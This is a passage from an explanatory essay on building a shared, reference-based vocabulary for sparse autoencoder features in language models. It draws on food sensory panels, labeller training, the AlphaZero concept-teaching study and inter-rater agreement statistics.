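*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that feature descriptions can score lower when the test includes near misses. For eight language models, a labelling model described 100 randomly chosen features, and another model judged new texts using only the descriptions. The score was the probability that the judge would rank an activating text above an inactive one, so guessing would give 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 when the inactive texts were random. They fell to between 0.64 and 0.71 when the inactive texts were near misses, taken from places where a feature with a similar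 direction was active. The labelling model had seen only activating examples. Seeing near misses as well might have helped it write narrower descriptions, but the experiment didn't test that.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* uses near misses to improve labels. It observes that machine-written explanations tend to be too broad, so it looks for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. These sentences expose wrong explanations more effectively.

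Researchers can also construct near misses by separating a concept from the words that usually accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, suspect that some supposed "reasoning" features respond to such words instead of to reasoning. They test this by inserting tokens into texts and by having a language model write counterexamples. A reference set for a reasoning feature should include texts that contain these words but no reasoning, such as a shopping list with "therefore" in it, and texts that contain reasoning without these words, such as an argument with no connecting words.

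Some near misses seem to fit the concept perfectly. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 activating examples of a feature, but no description, and asked for ten similar texts. They then measured the proportion of the new texts that activated the feature. They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and excluded those that were too rare or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061.

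Most of these features responded reliably to the new texts. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 were active on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters were shown 62 of the texts that had not activated their features alongside real activating examples, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of texts that did activate the features. Absorption could explain some of these failures. A reference set should list such texts as known exceptions, because readers will otherwise expect the feature to be active on them.

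No finite set of texts can rule out every other meaning. In practice, we can test a set by checking whether people who have studied it can predict the feature's activity on new texts, including new near misses. Tian and colleagues' method suggests a harder test, in which people write new texts that should activate the feature. This requires them to produce the concept themselves rather than just compare a text with the examples.

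### Evidence that references help

Support for references comes mostly from long practice, and published panels offer little controlled evidence. In *A Study on the Influence of the Use of Sulphur Dioxide*, a paper on brandy, judges smelled and tasted labelled references and then tried to identify them without the labels. They were right every time for "fruity", "spiced" and "sweetness", but only 20% of the time for "toasted", so a single exposure was clearly not enough for some terms. The exercise had no comparison group without references, so it can't show how much the references helped.

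The cookie lexicon has no reference sample for "powdery mouthcoat", yet the panel's ratings for that term differed clearly between products, among both the crispy cookies and the chewy ones. Each panelist had more than 1,000 hours of experience, which probably helped. The definition also includes a procedure: chew up to 15 times, spit out the sample, and feel for powder with the tongue. An exact procedure may therefore partly substitute for a reference sample. For a model feature, the procedure could specify which token to look at and how much of the preceding text to read.

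Suwonsichon reports that most recent lexicons give an intensity for each reference, and says this could reduce variation between panelists' ratings. That is plausible, since people without a shared reference point may disagree about what a score of 5 means, but the review doesn't measure whether it does.

For features, Tian and colleagues have some evidence that examples can work better than descriptions. In preliminary trials, they added machine-written descriptions to the examples they gave the language model, and the texts it wrote then activated the features less often. They attribute this to descriptions that were too general. Descriptions are still useful, though, since they helped people more than examples did for some of Laina and colleagues' image groups.

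### What goes wrong with food references

References can vary from one purchase to the next, because fresh fruit varies with ripeness and manufacturers can change their recipes. The *doenjang* lexicon's reference for "flower" is just a flower from the city of Jeonju, and for "trash can" it allows either an extract of overripe vegetables or a commercial compost odour. Pure chemicals are more consistent. *Chemical and sensory characterization of the apple-like aroma in ‘Fenza 1’ banana* used isoamyl acetate for "banana-like" and hexyl acetate for "apple-like", which any laboratory can order. However, a single compound may not fully reproduce the smell of a real banana.

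References may also be hard to find abroad. Most of the references for *doenjang* are Korean products, so a panel elsewhere would have to import them or find substitutes and check that these illustrate the same terms. Translating the terms solves only part of the problem. Suwonsichon describes a soy sauce lexicon that American and Thai panels agreed on together, with each term in both languages.

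A shared collection of references can reduce this kind of divergence. Enright (2016) describes one from ASTM International, a standards organisation, that includes terms, definitions and product examples. Panels generate their own terms before consulting the collection, so its wording doesn't influence their first impressions.

Many samples also have several qualities at once. The *doenjang* lexicon's reference for "ammonia" is fully ripened skate, a fish that presumably also smells fishy, although "fishy" is a separate term. Some wine panels avoid this problem by adding the reference to wine. They can then compare a glass containing apple skin with a plain glass of the same wine, so that the apple is the only difference. A pair of texts such as "the roots of the equation" and "the root of the equation" isolates a feature in the same way.

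Digital texts avoid some of these problems. They don't spoil, anyone can copy them, and a fixed model and SAE produce practically the same activations every time. But researchers can't measure a feature's response to new texts without access to the model. Outsiders can read the published examples for Claude 3 Sonnet's features, for instance, but can't measure the features' activations on new texts because the model's weights aren't public.

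### A reference set for a feature

No one has yet published an agreed format for feature references, but existing studies suggest that a reference should begin with examples that activate the feature at different strengths. To choose examples for its labelling models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* divided each feature's nonzero activations into quartiles, then took up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) showed its labelling model the documents with the highest activations, some of those with the lowest, and some that didn't activate the feature. A reference set could combine the two approaches and include several kinds of writing at each strength.

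Each example should include enough surrounding text to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues found that many features stopped activating on their own examples when only ten tokens were kept on either side of the active one. A short excerpt may be easier to read, but the entry should also keep the full passage and mark the active tokens.

An entry should give each strength as a percentage of the feature's own maximum as well as a raw activation, because features have no common scale. An activation of 15 may be close to the maximum for one feature and weak for another. On the cookie panel's scale, a solution of 16% sugar and one of 0.20% caffeine both score 15 because panelists can compare how strong the two tastes seem.

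The second part consists of near misses. Some should come from texts that activate the most similar features, and others from small edits to examples that activate the feature. Texts that fit the definition but don't activate the feature should go in a separate list of exceptions.

The third part is the feature's vector, with the exact model and layer. An SAE feature has two vectors. Researchers steer with the decoder direction and measure activity with the encoder weights and the offset. These encoder parameters are enough to calculate the feature's activity on a new text if the SAE uses ReLU, but for a TopK SAE, researchers also need the rest of the dictionary to know whether the feature is among the $k$ that the SAE keeps.

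The last part records how the output changes when researchers amplify the feature. An experiment on verb agreement in "Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders" shows why testing one strength isn't enough. The full change replaced up to five feature activations in Gemma 2 2B with their values from a sentence whose subject required a different verb form. The model never switched to the other verb form at a quarter of this change, but it switched in 0.3% of cases at half, 65% at the full change and 79% at double. An entry based only on the half-strength result would wrongly suggest that these features had almost no effect on the verb.

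### What survives a move to another model

Different parts of an entry remain usable after different changes.

| Part of the entry | Another SAE for the same model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Still readable, but may fit no feature | Still readable, but may fit no feature |
| Texts, including near misses | Reusable as a test | Reusable as a test |
| Activation strengths | Need new measurements | Need new measurements |
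| Decoder direction | Still usable at the same layer | Needs a learned map |
| Output changes | The same for the same direction | Need a new test |

Within one model, a matching feature from another SAE can also have the same effect. In the verb experiment, replacing the edited features with their closest matches in another SAE changed the success rate only from 64.8% to 64.5%. The average cosine between the matched directions was 0.955, so the result applies to features that recur almost exactly.

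A different model represents text in a different space, often with a different number of dimensions, so its activations can't be compared with the old vector directly. *SAEVerbalizer* uses a learned map for this purpose. It runs the same text through both models and finds the table $W$ and offset $b$ that best predict the second model's activations from the first model's activations $x$:

$$A(x) = Wx + b$$

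To move a feature's direction $v$, it calculates how much adding $v$ to some activations $h$ changes the prediction:

$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv$$

The offset cancels, so the translated direction is $Wv$ regardless of $h$. The experiments mapped activations from two smaller Gemma 3 models to a larger one, using layers about a quarter of the way through each model. All three models divide text into the same tokens, so their activations were easy to pair.

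The map will translate any direction, even one for a feature that the second model doesn't have, so a translated vector may not represent the named feature. Researchers can test it with the reference texts. If the name still applies, the activating examples should score higher than the near misses on the new vector. When there is no map, researchers can run the same texts through the new model and look for a feature that separates the two groups. If they find none, the name doesn't apply to that model, or at least not to the SAE they searched.

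### When weaker activations look different

One objection to defining a feature by its examples is that the clearest ones can mislead. Viewers that show the strongest activations by default, such as the one *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, reveal only a tiny part of what a feature does. Gerasimov and colleagues report that stable GPT-2 features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average. At that rate, a feature would be active on 44,000 tokens in a sample of ten million, and the 20 strongest examples would be less than 0.05% of them.

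The concern is justified, because the labels that Paulo and colleagues generated from only the strongest examples had this weakness. But the problem is a poor choice of examples. The coffee panel solved a similar problem by separating "dark roast" from "roasted".

Labellers can check for the same problem by writing a definition from the strongest quartile of activations and testing it on each quartile separately. If it works equally well on all four, the weaker activations are probably fainter cases of the same thing. If it fails on the weaker quartiles, they should look for a second pattern there. If they find a clear one, the definition needs two parts. If they don't, they can limit the name to activations above a stated threshold.

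Activations below the threshold can still matter. Suppose 90% of a feature's active tokens have a strength of 1 and the other 10% have a strength of 20. In every 100 active tokens, the weak activations add up to 90 and the strong ones to 200, so the weak ones make up about 31% of the total activity. The entry should include a note that these weaker activations exist and that the name doesn't cover them.

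The viewer in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also groups texts by how strongly they activate a feature and plots the model's average prediction for each group. For a feature that responded to sports statistics, the model gave a high probability to "Sports" at every activation strength. This suggests that even the texts that activated it weakly were about sport, but someone would still have to read a few of them to find out whether they contained statistics.

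## Training and calibrating the people who label

Two people can study the same reference set and still apply the term differently. One may accept a borderline text that the other rejects, or pay attention to the wrong part of a sentence. Food panels deal with this by selecting people carefully and then training them together until their ratings are consistent.

### How food panels select and train people

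ISO 8586 is the international standard for selecting and training sensory assessors. Screening comes before training. For *Effects of Cognitive Style and Evaluation Context on Hedonic and Sensory Perception*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose a panel of eight people in their twenties to describe café latte, all of whom had done well in tests of basic tastes, flavours and textures. The researchers also wanted people who could describe sensations objectively and in varied terms, had no food allergies, and could keep attending for months.

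The latte panel trained twice a week for three months, about 48 hours in all. Panelists learned how the scale worked and repeatedly rated reference samples on it. The researchers checked whether panelists recognised each characteristic and used the scale consistently, and gave anyone who didn't more feedback and practice with the references. The panel also agreed on 25 terms, keeping only those every member accepted.

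Experienced panelists need less preparation for a new product. Ola and colleagues' seven cookie panelists spent six hours building their lexicon and 12 hours practising with it, or about 22 minutes of practice per term, but each had already spent over 1,000 hours evaluating food and drink. *Exploring The Sensory and Aroma Characteristics of Rakı* (Darıcı, 2026), a study of a Turkish aniseed spirit, used eight university staff with at least 300 hours of training under ISO 8586 and two related standards.

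The cookie panel rated all 24 products over three days and then rated them all again. Repeated ratings can reveal drift, a gradual change in how someone uses a term or a scale. If a panelist's scores for "powdery" are higher in the second round for nearly every cookie, the panelist is probably using the term or the scale differently, since the cookies are the same. In a longer project, panelists can rate a few old samples again every few weeks to check for drift.

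### How much training contributes

None of these panels can show how much training improved consistency, because no untrained group did the same rating task. Lee and colleagues came closest by having 77 untrained consumers taste the same six lattes and tick terms from the panel's list, first in a real café, then in a sensory booth and finally in a simulated café seen through a headset. In the simulated café, the consumers' combined results closely resembled the trained panel's, with a similarity of 0.88 on an index where 1 is a perfect match. The setting may have helped, but so may practice, since everyone had already used the terms twice. Averaging over 77 people also hides their individual disagreements. A large untrained group may therefore produce similar overall results to eight trained people, even if few of its members could replace a panelist.

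Experience without shared training seems to help people agree on descriptions much less. The wine experts in Croijmans and Majid's study seldom matched each other's descriptions, but they were describing the wines freely, not using a list of terms they had practised together. The result shows that years of tasting don't by themselves produce a common vocabulary, but not that panel training fails. Interpretability researchers who have browsed thousands of features may also lack a common vocabulary.

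### Whether an invented name helps people learn

A new name might help people learn a concept as well as talk about it. Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007), in *Language is not Just for Talking*, tested this with pictures of two kinds of alien. One kind had a flatter base and a subtle ridge on its head, and the other had a rounder base and a smoother head. Over nine rounds of 16 aliens, participants had to learn which kind to approach and which to avoid. A bell or buzzer after each response signaled whether they were right. Some participants then also saw or heard the name of the alien's kind, "leebish" or "grecious". The name added no information, because the bell or buzzer had already revealed the answer.

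In the second of two experiments, 75 people learned with written names, spoken names, no names, or an alien that moved up or down to show where it lived. People who received names learned faster than the others. The movement was as reliable a cue as a name, so the result suggests that words have a special effect on learning.

Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated this experiment online with the same aliens and 76 adults, 19 in each group. Names didn't speed up learning. Over the whole session, people who heard the names were right 4.6 percentage points more often than people without names, and people who read them were right 3.9 points less often, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, also report that the main result failed to replicate.

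The 2025 analysis treats the 684 round averages as independent, although each person supplied nine of them. This counts ordinary differences in ability between people as noise, so the test for faster learning could have missed a modest effect. The online participants also performed worse overall than the original students. A small benefit from names remains possible, but someone planning a vocabulary shouldn't rely on it.

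Vanek, Sóskuthy and Majid (2021), in *Consistent verbal labels promote odor category learning*, studied smells, which are closer to unnamed features because most languages have few words for them. Participants spent four days learning to sort odours into categories, and each odour came with an arbitrary word. Two groups smelled the same odours, but 81% of the pairings between words and odours were consistent for one group and only 25% for the other. The group with consistent words became significantly more accurate and began to improve on the third day, whereas inconsistent words delayed progress until after the fourth.

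Both groups learned with words, so the consistent words may have helped, or the inconsistent ones may have confused people. A later experiment with a similar design included a group without words. It trained 80 Chinese speakers in four groups of 20. The three groups that heard invented words scored somewhat higher than the group without words, but the differences weren't statistically significant. *Odor discrimination is immune to the effects of verbal labels* reports that labels didn't improve people's overall ability to tell odours apart.

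A computational model in *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* offers one possible explanation for the mixed results. In the model, a label leads the learner to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds up learning if the expectation is right and slows it down if it is wrong. For example, people told that a feature is called "dorvel" might look for a kind of object even though the feature responds to a position in the sentence.

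For a feature vocabulary, the most useful of these findings is probably that inconsistent words can slow learning. If several labellers teach "dorvel" with slightly different boundaries, newcomers may learn more slowly than they would from examples alone. The labellers should therefore agree on the definition and the reference set before they teach the name to anyone else.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

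The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concept comes from an experiment that gave the concepts no names. The chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal activity for concepts behind its plans and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

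AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it had rated lower, and looked for a direction $v$ in its activations that separated them at every step. Write $z_t^+$ for the activations at step $t$ of the chosen continuation and $z_t^-$ for those of a lower-rated one. The problem was to find

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

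Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version also needs a margin between the two sides. Suppose the activations are (2, 5) for the chosen continuation and (1, 5) for the other, and the margin is 1. The smallest solution is $v = (1, 0)$, which ignores the activation that the two continuations share. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

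They used only positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts that it had learned late in training. They then filtered the results in two ways:

- **Teachability.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
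- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from AlphaZero's activations on its own games and from its activations on human games. They kept the concept only if its own games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters, so success in teaching them says little about how teachable a typical direction is.

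Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never gave the grandmasters a label for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
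| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small for these counts. The smallest standard error that fits the counts and the average is 0.32, with five concepts up by two puzzles, three up by one and two down by one. The result is still encouraging but much less certain than it appears, because the average gain is less than three standard errors above zero instead of the seven implied by the reported figures.

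The experiment also had no control group, although the researchers had used one when teaching earlier versions of AlphaZero. The versions trained on random positions improved less than those trained on positions chosen for the concept. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising solutions might have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. A second group of grandmasters could have served as a control by studying AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then taking the same final test.

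One example shows how hard these concepts are to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked a pawn advance to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn left the opposing king exposed, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the way AlphaZero combined it with the sacrifice may be new. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

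An earlier preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another. These answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what the grandmasters had noticed. The preprint also describes a concept that involved valuing space over material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle for this concept before the training but rejected its move in another afterwards.

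The experiment suggests that experts can learn a machine's concept from examples alone. Its main limitation for building a shared vocabulary is that each grandmaster studied different concepts, so it couldn't test whether two experts who study the same examples learn the same concept.

### A calibration course for feature labellers

A course for feature labellers could borrow its structure from food panels. An important advantage is that the trainer can run the model on any text and tell labellers whether the feature was active, while a food trainer can usually tell panelists only what score the panel has agreed on for a reference.

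For screening, applicants could do Paulo and Belrose's task of spotting which of five texts doesn't activate a feature, using features that other people have already learned reliably. They could also write a definition for someone else to apply, since noticing a pattern and explaining it are different skills. Some features will require specialist knowledge. For example, someone who can't read Python shouldn't label a feature that responds to errors in Python code.

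Labellers would begin with artificial features whose rules the organisers have written, such as "plural nouns in mathematical text". They would study examples, write their own definition and compare it with the real rule. They would then move on to real features, whose activations are known but whose definitions are uncertain. For each new text, they would decide whether it activates the feature and then see the answer. About half of the inactive texts should be near misses. Organisers should leave out known exceptions, such as the word "short" when a feature responds to other words starting with S but not to that one. Otherwise labellers will learn to distort a sensible definition to fit a few odd cases.

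Feedback should also point out patterns in the errors, such as "you accepted six of the eight singular nouns", because labellers can't tell what to change from a score of 75%.

Blind repeats are harder to arrange with texts than with food because people remember sentences. Food panels serve samples under random three-digit codes, so a panelist may not realise that a latte has been served before. With texts, organisers can leave several days between repeats or change a detail that barely affects the feature's response. For example, "the roots of the equation" could return as "the roots of the polynomial" if the feature responds about equally to both. A labeller who accepts one and rejects the other is either guessing or has changed where they draw the boundary.

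The course also needs a pass mark. Suppose the final test for a feature has 40 new texts, half of which activate it, and the pass mark is 32, or 80%. A labeller who is right 90% of the time will pass about 98% of the time, one who is right 70% of the time will pass about 11% of the time, and one who guesses will almost never pass. But this mark is fair only for features that people can learn. It would have failed many capable people on the near-neighbour tests in Laina and colleagues' image study. A few experienced labellers should therefore try the course first, and the organisers should drop any practice feature on which none of them improves.

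After the course, organisers can check for drift by mixing new texts with known activations into the regular work. Because the texts are new, labellers can't recognise them from earlier sessions. A rise in a labeller's share of false acceptances would show that their definition has become looser.

### When training only teaches agreement

Training labelers for consistency rewards them for agreeing, and they can learn to agree without perceiving what a term is supposed to describe. A panelist tasting lattes who notices a real flavour that the others miss may look inconsistent, and extra feedback could teach that person to stop reporting it. Accepting only unanimous terms could similarly exclude a term for a real feature that only some people notice.

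Words can make people more alike even when they don't talk to each other. In *Mind Melds*, Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) showed students unfamiliar shapes from two categories that were easy to tell apart but hard to name. In each of 243 trials, the students saw a shape and then picked it out from a pair. With each shape, 41 students heard a nonsense word for its category, "talp" or "gek", and 43 heard white noise. Both groups got about 98% of the matches right. They then arranged 20 shapes on a screen by similarity, as did a third group of 45 with no earlier exposure to the shapes.

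Students who had heard the words separated the two categories more sharply, and their arrangements were more alike than those of students who had heard noise. Nobody had persuaded anyone, so imitation can't explain the result. Suffill and colleagues think the words led people to see the shapes more categorically. But in earlier work with pictures of mountains, nonsense words made groupings more alike only when people were trying to coordinate, so the wish to agree can matter too.

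In the shape experiment, the words marked categories that were already visible. The researchers measured agreement by comparing people's arrangements with one another, not with a correct answer. Words that divided the shapes badly might also have increased agreement, but the experiment didn't test this.

Tests on unseen texts can reveal when labellers have learned to agree on a wrong description of a feature. Suppose a trainer believes that a feature responds to mathematics, when it responds only to plural nouns in mathematics. After training, every labeller may confidently accept "the root of the equation", but the organisers can check the feature's activation and see that they are all wrong. A food panel has no comparable check on whether a paste really smells "medicinal".

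If all the activating texts come from textbooks and all the near misses come from recipes, labellers can pass the test by recognising textbooks. The unseen texts in the test should therefore include kinds of writing that were not in the training texts, and pairs of sentences that differ only in the relevant detail. Labellers should answer alone before any discussion, and the organisers should keep those first answers. When one person disagrees with the rest and the feature's activation matches that person's answer, the definition probably needs to change.

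Organisers can also train two groups separately, with different trainers and different halves of the reference set, then give both groups the same unseen texts to label. If members agree within each group but the two groups disagree, at least one group has learned its trainer's habits instead of the feature.

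## Measuring whether labellers agree

Two trained labellers may disagree about a text for several reasons. One may not see the pattern at all, or may apply the term differently from one week to the next. Or each may have a clear, consistent idea of the term that differs from the other's. Each problem has a different remedy, so food scientists check for them separately.

### Discrimination, repeatability and agreement

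Discrimination is a panelist's ability to tell samples apart, and repeatability is the ability to give the same sample the same score in later sessions. The researchers behind *Sensory properties of Australian bunya nuts* checked both before they interpreted their panel's ratings. Agreement is how closely a panelist's scores match those of the other panelists. Suppose most of a panel scores three samples 2, 5 and 8, but three panelists do something else:

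| Panelist | First session | Second session | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | Doesn't tell the samples apart |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | 6, 3, 4 | Doesn't repeat the first scores |
| C | 8, 5, 2 | 8, 5, 2 | Disagrees with the panel |

Panelist C may only have misread the scale, whereas A may need clearer reference standards and B more practice.

Food scientists usually examine all three abilities with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. If panelist $j$ gives sample $i$ the score $y_{ijk}$ in session $k$, a simple version is

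$$y_{ijk} = \mu + s_i + p_j + (sp)_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is the effect of the sample, and $p_j$ is the panelist's general tendency to score high or low. The term $(sp)_{ij}$ is that panelist's disagreement with the rest of the panel about that sample, and $e_{ijk}$ is whatever changes when the same person rates the same sample again. Large sample effects show that the panel can tell the samples apart. Large values of $(sp)_{ij}$ indicate disagreement, and large values of $e_{ijk}$ indicate poor repeatability.

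A panel can discriminate well even if its members disagree. In *Heat Treatment, Cultivar and Formulation Modify the Sensory Properties and Consumer Acceptability*, a study of gels made from faba beans, the panel told the gels apart on 14 of 17 terms, but on 10 of those 14, panelists disagreed significantly about particular gels. The gels were about equally strong in the other three terms (yeast, broth and mushroom), so the panelists had no difference to detect. The cookies in *Effect of xylo‐oligosaccharides (XOS) addition on technological and sensory attributes of cookies* were likewise too similar in salt and baking soda odour for panelists to separate them well. A fair test of discrimination therefore needs samples known to differ. For a model feature, organisers can pick texts whose measured activations differ.

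Poor repeatability may also come from differences between samples. The panel in *Development of the lexicon, trained panel validation and sensory profiling* gave plant-based meatballs different scores for outer colour in different sessions, possibly because the staff had removed the tomato sauce differently. The same study found no significant disagreement between judges on most terms and reported this as a sign of good agreement. But a significance test on a small panel can easily miss real disagreement, so the size of the disagreement is more informative than a result of "not significant".

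One way to measure agreement is to correlate each panelist's scores with the panel's averages, as *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives* does. This reveals a panelist who ranks the olives differently from the others, but not one who scores every olive two points too high, because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the correlation.

Researchers sometimes exclude a panelist who performs badly. In *Sensory Profiling of Burdekin Plum Leathers and Consumer Acceptability*, the researchers removed the least repeatable of 12 panelists, after which five fruit leathers differed significantly in dark fruit aroma, a term that particularly interested them. Poor repeatability is a good reason to exclude someone, but researchers who can see how each exclusion changes the results may be tempted to choose the one that gives the results they want. Organisers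 of a feature panel should set the exclusion rule before they look at the results.

### Correcting for chance

Two labellers can agree on most texts simply because most texts don't activate the feature. Suppose each judges the same 100 texts and marks 10 as active, and they disagree on 10 texts:

| | Second labeller: active | Second labeller: inactive |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: active | 5 | 5 |
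| First labeller: inactive | 5 | 85 |

The two labellers agree on 90% of the 100 texts, but 85 of those 90 are texts that neither marked as active. At least one of them marked each of the other 15 texts, and they agree on only five of these. Two people who each marked 10 of the 100 texts at random would agree on 82% on average, since $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

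$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 100 texts, and its rough 95% range is 0.12 to 0.77.

Kappa depends on how common the active texts are. If each labeller had marked 50 texts and they had still disagreed on 10, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. So a kappa from a test where half the texts activate the feature isn't comparable with one from ordinary text, where few do.

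For ordered categories, such as a plausibility rating from 1 to 5, weighted kappa treats small differences as less serious than large ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that one rater scored $i$ and the other scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With these squared weights, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

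Krippendorff's alpha also works for more than two raters, and it tolerates gaps, as when five labellers each judge a different part of a large collection. It compares the average disagreement within items, $D_o$, with the average disagreement $D_e$ between ratings drawn at random from the whole set:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the example, the labellers disagree on 10% of the texts. Of their 200 answers, 20 are "active" and 180 are "inactive", so two answers drawn at random differ 18.1% of the time. Alpha is $1 - 0.100/0.181 \approx 0.45$, almost the same as kappa. For numerical ratings, researchers measure how far apart the numbers are instead of whether they match.

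The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose one rater scores three texts 2, 5 and 8 and another scores them 4, 7 and 10. The correlation between the raters is 1, but the two scores for each text have a variance of 2. The texts' averages, 3, 6 and 9, have a variance of 9. Variation within texts accounts for 2/2 = 1 of that 9, because each average combines two scores, which leaves a variance of 8 between texts. The ICC is therefore 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80. It is below 1 because it counts the constant difference between the raters as disagreement. This calculation gives a negative ICC when the averages vary less than the variation within texts alone would lead us to expect.

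| Statistic | Suitable ratings | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, such as active or inactive | Two, who both rate every item |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two, who both rate every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any kind, with a suitable distance | Any number, with gaps allowed |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Two or more, usually with no gaps |

Like kappa, the ICC falls when the items hardly differ, even if the raters are as careful as before.

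### How far people agree about features

People can agree closely on whether a finished description is plausible, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Input to Output*. They built an automated agent that writes three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it makes the model produce, and how the two are related. Two of the paper's authors independently rated descriptions of 40 features without seeing the automated scores. Their ratings of the stated relation's plausibility had a weighted kappa of 0.84, and 92.5% were within one point of each other.

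The two researchers agreed less when they had to classify the relation themselves. The options were "equivalent" (both descriptions express the same concept), "shift" (the concepts differ but have a clear connection) and "break" (the evidence shows no connection). They chose the same option for 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.58 and a rough 95% range of 0.38 to 0.78. These figures imply a chance agreement of 29%. Chance agreement would be at least 33% if both had used the three options in the same proportions, so they must have used them in different proportions. Training could probably reduce this disagreement, since the two could review the features they classified differently and agree on where "equivalent" ends.

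Liu and colleagues' main finding comes from 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed automated tests. Using a language model and their own review, they classed the two descriptions as something other than equivalent for 70.7% of these features. They called a feature that responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu a shift, but classed one that responded to construction materials and promoted words such as "mortar" as equivalent. Other researchers might reasonably draw the line elsewhere, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the result supports recording a feature's output effects separately in its lexicon entry.

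The high kappa for plausibility is also limited evidence of a shared vocabulary. Both researchers read the same finished descriptions, and neither had to coin a name or apply one to new texts. They could both find "tourism cues evoke destinations" plausible and still disagree about whether a text on business travel should activate the feature.

A comparison by Jin and colleagues comes closer to testing the use of a description. Three people studied 15 activating examples for each of 30 features, wrote their own one-sentence descriptions, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate each feature. GPT-5-mini did the same task. The people's predictions matched the model's on 96.7% to 97.8% of the texts.

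Jin and colleagues didn't correct these figures for chance, but agreement would still be high if they had. Even if only one text in 15 had been active, the average match of 97.3% would give a kappa of about 0.78. They also didn't compare the three people with one another, but two people who differ from the model on 2.2% and 3.3% of the texts can differ from each other on at most 5.5%.

People and the model agreed less about individual features' scores. Each feature's score was the share of correct predictions, and the correlation between people's scores and the model's averaged 0.74. This is compatible with a match of 97.3%, which leaves about 12 differing answers out of 450. If most features score close to the maximum, 12 answers are enough to change their order.

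Jin and colleagues compared people's predictions but not the descriptions behind them, so people may have used quite different words for the same set of texts. The test was also fairly easy, at least in the example they print, where the feature responds to round shapes and most of the other texts concern unrelated subjects. Texts that almost fit the feature would have shown whether the descriptions also agreed on borderline cases.

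### When a second test gives a different score

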